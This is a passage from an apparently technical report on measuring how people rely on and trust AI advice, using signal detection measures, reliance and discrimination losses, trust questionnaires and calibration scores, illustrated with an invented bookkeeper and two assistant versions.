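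With highlighting, the figures were 39% and 31%, a wider gap. Participants' accuracy rose by 2.5 points between their first and final answers with highlighting, but fell by 1.6 points without it. Average trust was almost the same in both groups, at 4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale, so the trust questionnaire would not have detected the difference.

The same experiment shows how much complementarity depends on the choice of cases. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but Schemmer and colleagues selected reviews so that it was right on exactly half of the 16 each participant saw. With highlighting, final accuracy was 56%, above the AI's 50% on those reviews but far below its 86% on ordinary ones. The small number of reviews also makes individual scores unstable. A participant who is right a little over half the time alone has only about four cases of each kind of disagreement with the AI,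 so one changed answer moves their score by about 25 points.

Researchers also use different denominators for reliance rates, and the rates are comparable between studies only if the denominators are the same. *AI, Take the Wheel* reported 3.9% under-reliance and 1.7% over-reliance in its trivia tournament, but under-reliance was 64.5% in cases where one of the two AI teammates had confirmed the human players' wrong answer. The tournament had open-ended questions, and in 5.5% of cases where neither the players nor the AI had the answer at first, the team still found it. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance don't count these successes, which may be among the best reasons to have a team.

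### Hit rates, false alarms and discrimination

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates discrimination from a person's general willingness to follow advice. The hit rate is the share of right advice that the person follows, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice that they follow. Among disagreements these are relative AI reliance and 1 minus relative self-reliance. The measure of discrimination is

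*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a rate into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, so that *z*(50%) = 0 and *z*(75%) = 0.67. A *d*′ of 0 means that the person follows wrong advice as readily as right advice. The companion measure of willingness, called bias or criterion, is

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

and it falls below 0 when the person leans towards acceptance.

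With version A the hit rate is 75% and the false-alarm rate is 50%, which gives a *d*′ of 0.67 and a *c* of −0.34. With version B the rates are 92% and 93%, so *d*′ drops to −0.08 and *c* to −1.42. The bookkeeper accepts nearly everything from version B and no longer distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

These figures use disagreements only. If the researcher includes all 100 cases, *d*′ mixes the ability to judge advice with the ability to do the task. Version A then has a hit rate of 74/80 and a false-alarm rate of 13/20, and its *d*′ rises to 1.05, which could be mistaken for good discrimination. A bookkeeper who never read the advice would get the same *d*′, because their own answers would match 56 of the assistant's 80 right answers and 6 of its 20 wrong ones.

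Some researchers use *d*′ to measure performance on the task itself. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), 290 people judged whether a theme was present in a text, with various forms of AI assistance, and a hit meant detecting a theme that was there. In *Beyond AI advice*, a hit meant accepting correct advice. The two values of *d*′ are not comparable, because an AI's help can make someone better at the task without making them better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

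Extreme rates need a correction. If the bookkeeper had followed all 14 wrong answers, *z*(100%) would be infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total in such cases. Here that would give 14.5/15, or 97%. With only 14 wrong answers, the correction largely determines the result.

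Many researchers prefer to measure appropriate reliance with a single score, the share of cases in which people followed right advice or rejected wrong advice. Like team accuracy, this score can rise just because people follow more advice from an AI that is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the score by 2.1 points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on how often they followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper therefore does not present the higher score as evidence that explanations helped participants tell right advice from wrong.

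### Relying too much and relying on the wrong cases

The usual way of counting gives contradictory results for version B. The team got 79 cases right and would have got 80 by always following the assistant, which suggests that the bookkeeper relied on it too little. Yet of the 15 disagreements that ended in a wrong decision, 13 were cases of over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, attribute this contradiction to a definition that mixes two problems. A person may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or may follow it a reasonable number of times but in the wrong cases.

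Their framework compares the team's actual score with what a rational decision-maker could achieve by choosing between the person's first answer and the AI's. It needs three reference points. The baseline is the score for always siding with whichever of the two is better on average. The benchmark is the score for making the best choice in each case with all the information available. The matched benchmark is the best score possible for someone who sides with the AI in the same share of disagreements as the real person did. The losses are then

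reliance loss = (benchmark − matched benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (matched benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

In the bookkeeper example, suppose that 22 of the 38 disagreements concern familiar questions, on which the assistant is right 20 times. The other 16 concern new tax rules, on which it is right 4 times. A rational bookkeeper who knew this would follow the assistant on the familiar questions but not on the new rules, and would get 56 + 20 + 12 = 88 cases right. The baseline is 80, so combining the two sources of answers can add up to 8 correct cases.

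With version A, the bookkeeper followed the assistant in 25 disagreements, 3 more than the ideal 22. The best way to follow it 25 times is to accept all 22 of its answers on familiar cases and 3 on the new rules. Each of those 3 reduces the number of correct cases by an average of 0.5, because the assistant is right in a quarter of the disagreements on the new rules and the bookkeeper in three quarters.

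| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which the bookkeeper followed the assistant | 25 | 35 |
| Benchmark | 88 | 88 |
| Matched benchmark | 86.5 | 81.5 |
| Actual score | 81 | 79 |
| Reliance loss | 1.5/8 = 19% | 6.5/8 = 81% |
| Discrimination loss | 5.5/8 = 69% | 2.5/8 = 31% |

With version A, most of the loss comes from the bookkeeper following the assistant on the wrong questions, so a warning about new tax rules might help. With version B, the bigger problem is that the bookkeeper follows the assistant too often. The losses for version B add up to more than 100% because the team did worse than the baseline.

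Discrimination loss is not a substitute for *d*′. It is smaller with version B, although the bookkeeper's *d*′ was better with version A. High reliance limits the loss that poor discrimination can cause, because someone who rejects only three answers has few opportunities to reject correct ones by mistake.

The separation can change how an experiment is interpreted. Guo and colleagues re-analysed a study by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. The teams achieved complementarity, but explanations did not improve their results. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this accounted for little of the loss in performance. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, which suggests that a general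 warning to trust the AI less would have helped little.

In another of the re-analysed experiments, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by adding their answers to the AI's. This left hardly any room for complementarity, so a shortfall in that experiment is weak evidence of how well people use advice.

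In a third experiment, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. The re-analysis showed that participants with the AI's help gave better probability estimates than people alone, but their yes-or-no predictions were about as good as without it. Measuring only the accuracy of the yes-or-no answers would have missed the benefit.

The framework's weak point is its benchmark, which depends on what a rational person could have known. When every case is a different piece of text, nobody can observe how often the AI is right on identical cases. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper bound, which assumes the decision-maker knew which answer would turn out right in each case, and a lower bound, which groups similar cases. The bookkeeper's upper bound would be 94, which no real person could expect to reach, and using it would increase version A's discrimination loss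 from 5.5 cases to 12. They used the upper bound for their main figures, which probably exaggerates how badly people discriminate, but they report that their conclusions held when they grouped the cases.

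## Trust questionnaires and what they measure

Researchers can count how often a person follows an AI's advice, but trust is an attitude, so they usually have to ask about it. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it by questionnaire. The same change in a trust score can mean different things depending on the questionnaire and on how the researchers combined its items.

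### The main instruments

The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust between People and Automation scale (the Jian scale), which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The table compares it with some alternatives.

| Questionnaire | Items | Subscales | Sample item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian scale | 12 | Trust (7 items) and distrust (5), originally combined into one score | "I am confident in the system" |
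| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, second version | 20 | Performance trust (reliable, competent) and moral trust (ethical, transparent, benevolent) | "Sincere", rated for how well it describes the AI |
| Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) | 9 | Understanding (4) and performance (5) | "I understand the limitations of the system" |
| Single slider | 1 | None | "How much do you trust this answer?", from 0 to 100 |

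The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust lets people mark a word as not applicable, which helps because some think a machine cannot be sincere or insincere. Its moral subscales suit studies of sycophantic AI, since a bookkeeper might find an assistant skilled but insincere. TOAST asks whether people understand the system as well as whether it performs well, and the answers can diverge. A bookkeeper who learns that the assistant often misapplies new tax rules understands it better but has less reason to trust it.

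The Trust in AI Scale has 30 items, which is manageable in a one-off survey but too many to repeat during an experiment. A recent short form of the Jian scale keeps only three of the original 12. When participants rate their trust after each of 40 answers, a single slider is usually the only practical choice. But a slider leaves each person to decide what "trust" covers, and the researcher cannot check one item against another. Scharowski and colleagues advise against single items for complex concepts, though they used a slider to check how risky their scenarios seemed.

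Researchers often adapt the Jian scale by replacing "the system" with "the AI". According to Scharowski and colleagues, they rarely check that the altered version still works, although the term used for a technology affects how people judge it. One of the seven trust items also needs care in a study of updates because it is about the person's familiarity with the system, and familiarity grows with use even if the AI gets no better.

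### Reliability and factor structure

Reliability is how free a score is from random error. Researchers usually estimate it with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely people's answers to the different items agree. If the items have similar variances, alpha is approximately

α = *k* × *r* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*]

where *k* is the number of items and *r* is the average correlation between them. With an average correlation of 0.6, three items give an alpha of 0.82 and twelve give 0.95, so a long scale can look reliable largely because it is long.

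A high alpha does not show that all the items measure the same thing. Suppose a researcher reverses the five distrust items of the Jian scale so that high numbers always mean a favourable view. Each item correlates at 0.6 with others of its kind, but trust items correlate at only 0.2 with distrust items. The average correlation is then 0.39 and alpha is 0.88, which most researchers would call good, although the scale measures two things.

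Factor analysis can detect this. It explains the correlations between items using a small number of underlying variables, called factors. In a confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies in advance which items belong to which factor, then tests how closely this model reproduces the correlations in the data.

### Trust and distrust as separate factors

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension because ratings of the two were almost perfectly negatively correlated in their data (−0.95 to −0.96). Scharowski and colleagues tested whether this holds for AI. They recruited 1,500 people online and showed each person a video of a chatbot and a video of an automated car. The AI worked properly in one video and failed in the other.

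The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, saying for instance that a mouse is smaller than an elephant. The bad one said that the sky is brown and that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. After each video, participants filled in the Jian scale, then other questionnaires about trust and emotions. Scharowski and colleagues excluded 15 people, for instance because they had not finished the survey or did not report living in the United States. This left 1,485 participants and 2,970 complete sets of answers.

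The researchers compared a one-factor model with one that has separate factors for trust and distrust, using three standard measures of fit. RMSEA measures misfit, adjusted for the model's complexity. SRMR is the typical gap between the observed and predicted correlations. CFI measures how much better the model fits than one in which the items are unrelated.

| Measure of fit | Desired value | One factor | Two factors |
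|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | Below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR | 0.08 or less | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI | 0.95 or more | 0.887 | 0.952 |

The one-factor model missed all three targets. The two-factor model met two of them but still had a high RMSEA, so it is clearly the better model but not a close fit. Alpha was 0.94 for the trust items and 0.88 for the distrust items.

The trust and distrust scores both separated good AI from bad. Trust averaged 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, while distrust averaged 2.31 and 4.81. For the good and bad cars, trust averaged 4.10 and 2.06, and distrust averaged 2.90 and 4.95.

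The correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70, well short of the figure that Jian and colleagues found. Even this probably overstates the link, because it combines people who had watched good AI with people who had watched bad AI. The quality of the AI accounted for 45% of the variance in trust and 41% of the variance in distrust. The correlation *r* among people who saw AI of the same quality should therefore roughly satisfy

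−0.70 = −√(0.45 × 0.41) + *r* × √(0.55 × 0.59)

which gives an *r* of about −0.5. Among people judging equally good systems, knowing how much someone trusts the AI leaves a lot unknown about how much they distrust it.

Trust and distrust also correlated differently with emotion. Positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, while negative feelings correlated at 0.46 with distrust and −0.32 with trust. If distrust were the reverse of trust, the two correlations in each pair would be equal in size and opposite in sign.

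The wording of the items may have produced part of this result. All five distrust items are negative statements, and some people misread negative statements or tend to agree with whatever they are shown. Either habit makes the negative items correlate and can create a second factor. Scharowski and colleagues accept this possibility but argue that there are independent theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust. The emotional differences only partly support this separation, because the measure of negative feelings also consists of negative words.

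The experiment was an easy test of the scale's sensitivity. Almost any questionnaire would distinguish a chatbot that answers that the sky is brown from one that doesn't, whereas a study of tuning may need to detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75%. Participants also watched the AI without making any decisions with its help, so the experiment could not show whether either score predicts reliance.

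### What a single score can hide

Many researchers still combine all 12 items. They reverse-code the distrust items, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and take the average:

single score = [7 × trust + 5 × (8 − distrust)] ÷ 12

*Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, which tested a tool for making decisions about aviation weather hazards, used this method. The average score was 4.02 with baseline support from the tool, 4.57 with moderate support and 4.58 with high support. We can't tell from these averages alone whether people with more support had more confidence in the tool, fewer suspicions about it, or both.

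Very different users can also receive the same score, as in these invented cases.

| User | Trust | Distrust | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has barely used the assistant | 2.0 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Has moderate trust and moderate doubts | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Relies on it for depreciation but has caught it inventing tax rules | 6.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 |

The new user has no basis for an opinion, while the experienced one has strong reasons both to trust and to distrust the assistant, depending on the task. Scharowski and colleagues consider the experienced user's combination of trust and distrust the most desirable one when an AI is good at some tasks and bad at others. A developer who saw only the three identical scores would have no reason to treat these users differently.

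A single score can also hide the effect of tuning. Suppose a developer makes an assistant more flattering, and bookkeepers become more confident in it but also more suspicious of its motives. Average trust rises from 4.0 to 5.0 and average distrust from 2.0 to 3.4. The single score is 4.83 both before and after, so the change appears to have had no effect. Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting the two averages separately, without reversing any items, which requires no change to the questionnaire.

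### Trust in generative AI

Measuring trust and distrust separately may not be enough for systems that hold conversations. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that people judge a chatbot both as a tool and as a social partner, and that older questionnaires mainly cover the first role. They wrote items for a new Human–AI Trust Scale from interviews and existing questionnaires, then surveyed people in China and the United States.

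They first ran an exploratory factor analysis, which looks for factors without specifying them in advance, on answers from 1,546 people. It produced four factors:

- affective trust, the emotional side of trust
- competence trust, which concerns how well the AI performs
- benevolence and integrity, which concerns its apparent intentions and honesty
- perceived risk

A confirmatory analysis with 1,426 people supported the same structure. Sun and colleagues also sorted respondents into six profiles by their combination of scores, because two people with the same overall trust may have arrived at it differently.

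These distinctions are useful when a developer changes an AI's tone. A warmer assistant might raise affective trust without changing competence trust, which would be reasonable if its accuracy had not changed. If competence trust also rose, users would have mistaken friendliness for skill. A single trust score would not distinguish these cases because it would rise in both.

Perceived risk is harder to interpret. It overlaps with distrust, but someone may trust an assistant fully and still consider the task risky because a mistake would have serious consequences. By Lee and See's definition, trust only matters when there is something to lose, so a high risk score does not necessarily indicate low trust. The survey also describes how people's attitudes to generative AI relate to one another, which is separate from whether those attitudes match the accuracy of the systems they use.

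### When scores from different groups are comparable

To compare trust in two versions of an AI, a researcher has to assume that the questionnaire works in the same way for both groups of users. This property is called measurement invariance. If it holds, people with equal trust give the same answers on average, whichever version they used. Factor analysis represents each answer as

answer = intercept + loading × trust + error

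The loading is how much the answer rises when trust rises by one unit, and the intercept is the average answer at a fixed reference level of trust. Invariance has three levels. Configural invariance means that the same items belong to the same factors in each group. Metric invariance requires equal loadings as well, and scalar invariance requires equal intercepts on top of that. A comparison of average scores needs all three, because the average difference on an item is

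difference in answers = difference in intercepts + loading × difference in trust

when the loadings are equal. If the intercepts differ, part of the apparent difference in trust comes from the questionnaire.

Suppose a developer makes the bookkeepers' assistant warmer without affecting their trust in it. The bookkeepers become more likely to agree that "the AI has integrity" because the assistant is friendlier, which raises the average answer to that item by 1.4 points and the average of the seven trust items by 0.2 points. That is about 0.16 standard deviations, given the spread of trust scores for Scharowski and colleagues' good chatbot, and researchers with a large enough sample would report it as an effect of warmth on trust. A rise confined to one item is a warning sign, because a real increase in trust should raise the scores on all the items that measure it.

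Randomly assigning people to versions of the AI makes the groups alike at the start, but using different versions can then change how they read the questionnaire items. A person may take "I am wary of the AI" to be about mistakes after a series of obvious errors, but about motives after a series of compliments.

Researchers can test for invariance by fitting the factor model to both groups twice, once with separate loadings and intercepts and once with equal ones. If the equal version fits much worse, the groups' averages are not safe to compare. The test needs many participants. Scharowski and colleagues aimed for at least 700 responses for each of their four videos, following a rule of thumb of 20 observations per estimated quantity. The typical study in Vereschak and colleagues' survey was far too small for this test. Researchers with small samples can at least report each item's average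 by group and share their data so that others can pool them.

Scharowski and colleagues examined the items separately for each video and found no substantial differences in item quality. They then ran the factor analysis on all the answers together and reported no formal test of invariance, so it is uncertain whether a point on the scale means the same for a working AI as for a failing one. The comparison between scores of 4.57 and 2.00 still holds, because no plausible shift in how people read the items would produce a gap that large. Studies of tuning usually report much smaller gaps, which such a shift could more easily produce.

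### Whether trust scores predict behaviour

A trust score would be most useful to a developer if it predicted what people do. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed research that measured both trust and dependence, meaning how much people use automation or follow its advice. They found that the average correlation across people was "quite low". Patton's 2023 dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reviewed the same relationship and put the average at 0.15.

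A correlation of 0.15 means that trust accounts for about 2% of the variance in dependence. If both measures follow a normal curve, a person from the more trusting half of a group has about a 55% chance of being in the more dependent half, compared with 50% for someone chosen at random.

The 25 correlations that Patton listed varied widely around the average, from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from a study with six participants. The research dates from 1992 to 2022, so the average may not apply to today's conversational assistants. Trust had a somewhat stronger link with monitoring, which is how much people look at the automation to check on it. The average correlation was −0.31, meaning that people who trusted more tended to check less, but it comes from two studies with 35 and 6 participants.

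Measurement error weakens any correlation and could explain part of the result. The observed correlation is roughly the true correlation times the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.94 and the measure of behaviour only 0.50, the multiplier is 0.69, and an observed correlation of 0.15 corresponds to a true one of about 0.22. Better instruments would therefore raise the observed correlation, but trust would remain a weak predictor of behaviour.

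Other influences on behaviour probably matter more. In a simulated warehouse task, Patton found that people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves. A bookkeeper who trusts an assistant somewhat but trusts their own judgement more may often override it, while a nervous beginner with the same trust score follows it. A difficult task can even increase dependence while reducing trust. *Transparent systems, opaque results* explains that people may rely on automation more when a task feels hard, but may trust it less if it also makes more visible errors on hard cases.

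Average trust scores can be informative about different versions of an AI even when the correlation across people is low. When everyone uses the same system, differences in trust come from personality, mood and how people use rating scales. When versions differ in accuracy, people can also respond to that difference. Patton and Wickens found that making automation more reliable increased both trust and dependence, but trust ratings rose twice as fast. The ratio depends on how one compares points on a rating scale with percentages of advice followed. Still, a developer who inferred a change in users' behaviour from a change in trust could easily overestimate it.

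*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023) provides a more recent test, using preference instead of trust. It reports two experiments, run with Andreas Kappes, with 138 and 578 participants. Participants first rated their preference from 0 (strongly prefer an AI adviser) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). The average in the first experiment was 56.78, slightly in favour of humans. Participants then played an investment game for real rewards, in which they chose an amount, received advice from an AI or a human, and made a final choice. On average, they moved 43% of the way towards the advice (a weight of advice of 0.43), with no measurable difference between AI and human advisers. The second experiment replicated these results.

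Musso concludes that preferences "barely matter", which goes a little too far. People with strong preferences did take more advice from the kind of adviser they preferred, so the small average preference may have been too weak to have a visible effect. The game also assigned everyone an adviser, and preferences could matter more in ordinary life, where people choose whom to ask. A preference is also a comparison between two advisers, so someone can prefer a human and still trust an AI a good deal.

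People's stated intention to take the advice predicted their behaviour better than their preference did. That fits the model Lee and See used, in which intentions come between attitudes and behaviour. A researcher who mainly wants to predict reliance may therefore do better to ask "Will you follow this assistant's advice on the next question?" than "Do you trust it?", although the answer would not measure trust.

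Trust can also change without any visible change in influence. *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) reports an experiment in which 403 US adults debated either government surveillance or social media with a chatbot that argued against their view. Some were told the chatbot was American and others that it was Chinese, but everyone talked to GPT-4o. Before the conversation, people who expected a Chinese chatbot reported less human-like trust, which concerns honesty and good intentions, but no less trust in its functionality. The label made no detectable difference to how far people changed their minds, and tests for the absence of an effect largely supported this result.

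Liu and colleagues measured trust before people heard any arguments, and the conversation may then have reduced the difference. The experiment shows that trust and persuasion do not always match, but because the topics were matters of opinion, it cannot show whether people followed wrong advice.

### The dispute over weak prediction

Researchers disagree about what these weak links imply for trust scales. If trust is an attitude, a scale only has to measure that attitude well, even when workload, self-confidence or a lack of alternatives keeps it from affecting behaviour. Scharowski and colleagues take this position and argue that recording only reliance does not measure trust. Patton also objects to using dependence as a measure of trust. On this view, a correlation of 0.15 describes how people's trust relates to their behaviour, and it would count against the Jian scale only if scores also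 failed to change when trust should, such as when a chatbot gets everything wrong.

That defence is sound, but it is little help to a safety evaluator who needs to know whether users will accept an AI's mistakes. Even if trust scores correlated strongly with dependence, the evaluator still would not know, because dependence includes following both right and wrong advice. To connect trust with over-reliance, the evaluator has to look separately at cases where the AI was wrong.

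A trust scale can still help explain a change in behaviour that the evaluator has already measured. Suppose bookkeepers follow more wrong answers after an update. If their trust in the assistant's competence has risen, the new version may be giving a false impression of skill, and the developer could make it state its doubts more clearly. If their trust is unchanged but their confidence in themselves has fallen, practice with feedback may help them more than clearer statements of doubt from the assistant. A steady trust score is weak evidence that an update is safe, as the fake-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues showed.

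## Combining trust ratings with accuracy

Versions A and B of the bookkeeper's assistant are each right in 80 of 100 cases, but the team gets 81 cases right with version A and 79 with version B. Suppose the bookkeeper also rates their trust in each version on a seven-point questionnaire, and the average rating is 4.8 for version A and 5.8 for version B. A researcher has to combine these ratings with the accuracy figures to judge whether the trust is too high or too low, and the usual ways of combining them can give opposite answers.

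### Subtracting accuracy from trust

The most direct method converts the rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracts the AI's accuracy:

rescaled trust = (rating − 1) ÷ 6

signed gap = rescaled trust − AI accuracy

Version A's 4.8 becomes 0.63 and version B's 5.8 becomes 0.80, so the signed gap is −0.17 for version A and 0 for version B. By this index, the bookkeeper trusts version A too little and is perfectly calibrated to version B. A developer who relied on the index would therefore keep version B, even though the firm makes more mistakes with it.

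The absolute gap is the signed gap without its sign. Researchers need it when they average over people, because positive and negative signed gaps cancel. If one bookkeeper's rescaled trust in an 80% accurate assistant is 0.60 and another's is 1.00, their signed gaps average 0, although each bookkeeper's trust is off by 0.20. However, because the absolute gap can't fall below 0, random error in the ratings tends to increase it, so an unreliable questionnaire can make people look badly calibrated.

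Version B's perfect score depends on how the formula converts the rating of 5.8 to a probability. The formula assumes that a 1 means "always wrong" and a 7 means "always right". But on two-option questions, an assistant that was always wrong would be as useful as one that was always right, because the bookkeeper could do the opposite of what it advised. The least useful assistant is right half the time. If a 1 stands for 50% accuracy and a 7 for 100%, the ratings become 0.82 for version A and 0.90 for version B. The bookkeeper is then almost perfectly calibrated to version A and trusts version B too much. Nothing in the questionnaire shows which conversion is correct.

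Researchers can avoid converting trust ratings to an accuracy scale by asking people to estimate how many of the AI's answers are right. Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, planned an experiment that measures trust, reliance and capability on scales with a true zero. Participants sort shapes on a conveyor belt and choose what share of the work to hand to a robot, which can sort 20%, 50% or 80% of its shapes in time. Such scales make the numbers easier to compare, but it isn't always best for reliance to equal accuracy, since the best policy with an 80% accurate assistant may be to follow it every time.

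The accuracy figure can also be unsuitable for the purpose. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot system that estimates the user's trust and the AI's trustworthiness during a conversation, then subtracts the second from the first. A gap above a chosen threshold counts as over-trust, and a gap equally far below zero counts as under-trust. They examined 144 logged steps from 15 sessions and traced two faults to the subtraction. The estimate of trustworthiness started from a general benchmark score instead of evidence about the user's task, and the system's interventions did not follow the risk even though the thresholds were designed to reflect it. They conclude that the system should test the evidence itself instead of two summary numbers. The bookkeeper's assistant has the same problem if it is good at familiar questions and poor at new tax rules. A gap of 0 could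 then combine too little trust in one kind of answer with too much in the other.

### Comparing changes in trust with changes in accuracy

Many researchers avoid the conversion by comparing systems. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 studies and found that the most common test was whether people rated a more reliable system as more trustworthy than a less reliable one. This test can show that people notice the difference, but not whether their trust in each system matches its accuracy. Someone who estimates that a 60% accurate system is 85% accurate and a 90% accurate one is 95% accurate ranks them correctly but trusts both too much.

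A more informative index divides one change by the other:

trust sensitivity = change in rescaled trust ÷ change in AI accuracy

In the earlier two-by-two example, sensitivity is 20/20 = 1.0 with the neutral tone and 12/20 = 0.6 with the warm one.

A higher sensitivity is not always better. Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015) warned in *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?* that people whose trust changes dramatically with reliability may be overreacting, and may then make poor decisions about when to rely on the system. For example, a user whose trust falls by 40 points after a 10-point drop in accuracy has a sensitivity of 4. A sensitivity of 1 does not show that the level of trust is right either, because a user's trust can match every change in accuracy exactly while staying 15 points too low.

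The index cannot be calculated for versions A and B because it would require dividing by zero: trust rose by 0.17, but accuracy did not change. Studies of tone often compare versions with the same accuracy. In these cases, it makes sense to report the change in trust by itself.

Eighteen papers in the survey by Wischnewski and colleagues compared people's behaviour with an ideal level of reliance. In one of them, participants could search images for dangerous vehicles themselves or leave the search to an automated aid, and earned credit for speed and accuracy. At one level of the aid's reliability, handing over 18 images counted as over-trust and handing over 10 as under-trust. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that participants may have used the aid simply to save effort.

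Some studies don't measure the AI's performance at all. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, for example, "calibration" means users' own judgement that their trust matches the system's performance. A bookkeeper who believed everything version B produced might well judge their trust perfectly calibrated.

### Ratings of single answers

An average rating cannot show whether the bookkeeper trusts the right answers more than the wrong ones. To find out, the researcher needs case-wise ratings, in which the bookkeeper states how likely each of the 100 answers is to be right. The invented ratings below have the same averages as before, 0.63 for version A and 0.80 for version B.

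| | Stated chance of being right | Answers | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 75% | 60 | 54 (90%) |
| Version A | 45% | 40 | 26 (65%) |
| Version B | 90% | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| Version B | 70% | 50 | 40 (80%) |

Expected calibration error measures how far the ratings are from the truth. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by rating, finds the absolute gap between the average rating and the accuracy in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the answers:

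expected calibration error = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |average rating in bin − accuracy in bin|

For version A this is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.17, and for version B it is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10. Version B still looks better, even though its two errors no longer cancel as they did in the signed gap.

The case-wise correlation measures discrimination. The researcher counts each right answer as 1 and each wrong one as 0, then correlates these values with the ratings:

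correlation = (average rating of right answers − average rating of wrong answers) × √[*p* × (1 − *p*)] ÷ standard deviation of ratings

where *p* is the AI's accuracy. With version A, right answers have an average rating of 0.65 and wrong ones 0.54, which gives a correlation of 0.31. With version B both averages are 0.80 and the correlation is 0.

Correlations are hard to compare between AIs of different accuracy, because the factor √[*p* × (1 − *p*)] shrinks when an AI is almost always right. The area under the curve (AUC) does not have this drawback. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination.

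| | Version A | Version B | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gap | −0.17 | 0 | B |
| Expected calibration error | 0.17 | 0.10 | B |
| Case-wise correlation | 0.31 | 0 | A |
| AUC | 0.69 | 0.50 | A |
| Correct team decisions (of 100) | 81 | 79 | A |

The bookkeeper underestimates version A but has some idea which of its answers to doubt. With version B, the ratings are closer to its actual accuracy on average but carry no information about which answers are wrong. If the bookkeeper rated all of version B's answers at exactly 80%, the calibration error would fall to 0, but the ratings would still show no discrimination between right and wrong answers.

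Researchers can measure both properties with the Brier score, the average squared difference between each rating and the result (1 or 0). A lower score is better, and the score has three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + *p* × (1 − *p*)

Reliability is calibration error with squared gaps, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is how far each bin's accuracy is from the overall accuracy, also squared, and higher is better. Version A scores 0.030 − 0.015 + 0.160 = 0.175, and version B scores 0.010 − 0 + 0.160 = 0.170. The totals are almost the same, but the parts show that the bookkeeper's ratings are less well calibrated for version A and don't track differences in accuracy at all for version B.

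Reliability and resolution can change separately. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous, before and after practising with an AI. In the group that saw the AI's most cautious probabilities, the reliability term fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while resolution rose by only 0.010, which was not clearly more than in the other groups. These participants had mainly learned to state less extreme probabilities. They rated the cells, not the AI's answers, so the result concerns confidence in their own judgement, but trust ratings could change in the same way.

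People seem to be poor at telling an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants read a language model's answer and explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants' estimates had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence, which participants did not see, had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

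Even an AUC above 0.7 is of limited use for filtering out errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model that is wrong 25% of the time and has a well-calibrated confidence score with an AUC of 0.71. Reducing the errors to 5% by discarding doubtful answers also discards 52% of the correct answers. Someone who sorted the answers with an AUC of 0.60 would discard even more correct ones.

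Better ratings do not guarantee better decisions either. Steyvers and colleagues also collected ratings of explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence, then kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. Calibration error and AUC both improved, but participants' own answers did not become more accurate. The multiple-choice questions were hard, and few participants had expert knowledge of them. When participants rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful helps only if the person can find a better one. The bookkeeper's task is easier because there are only two options, so rejecting a wrong answer always leaves the right one.

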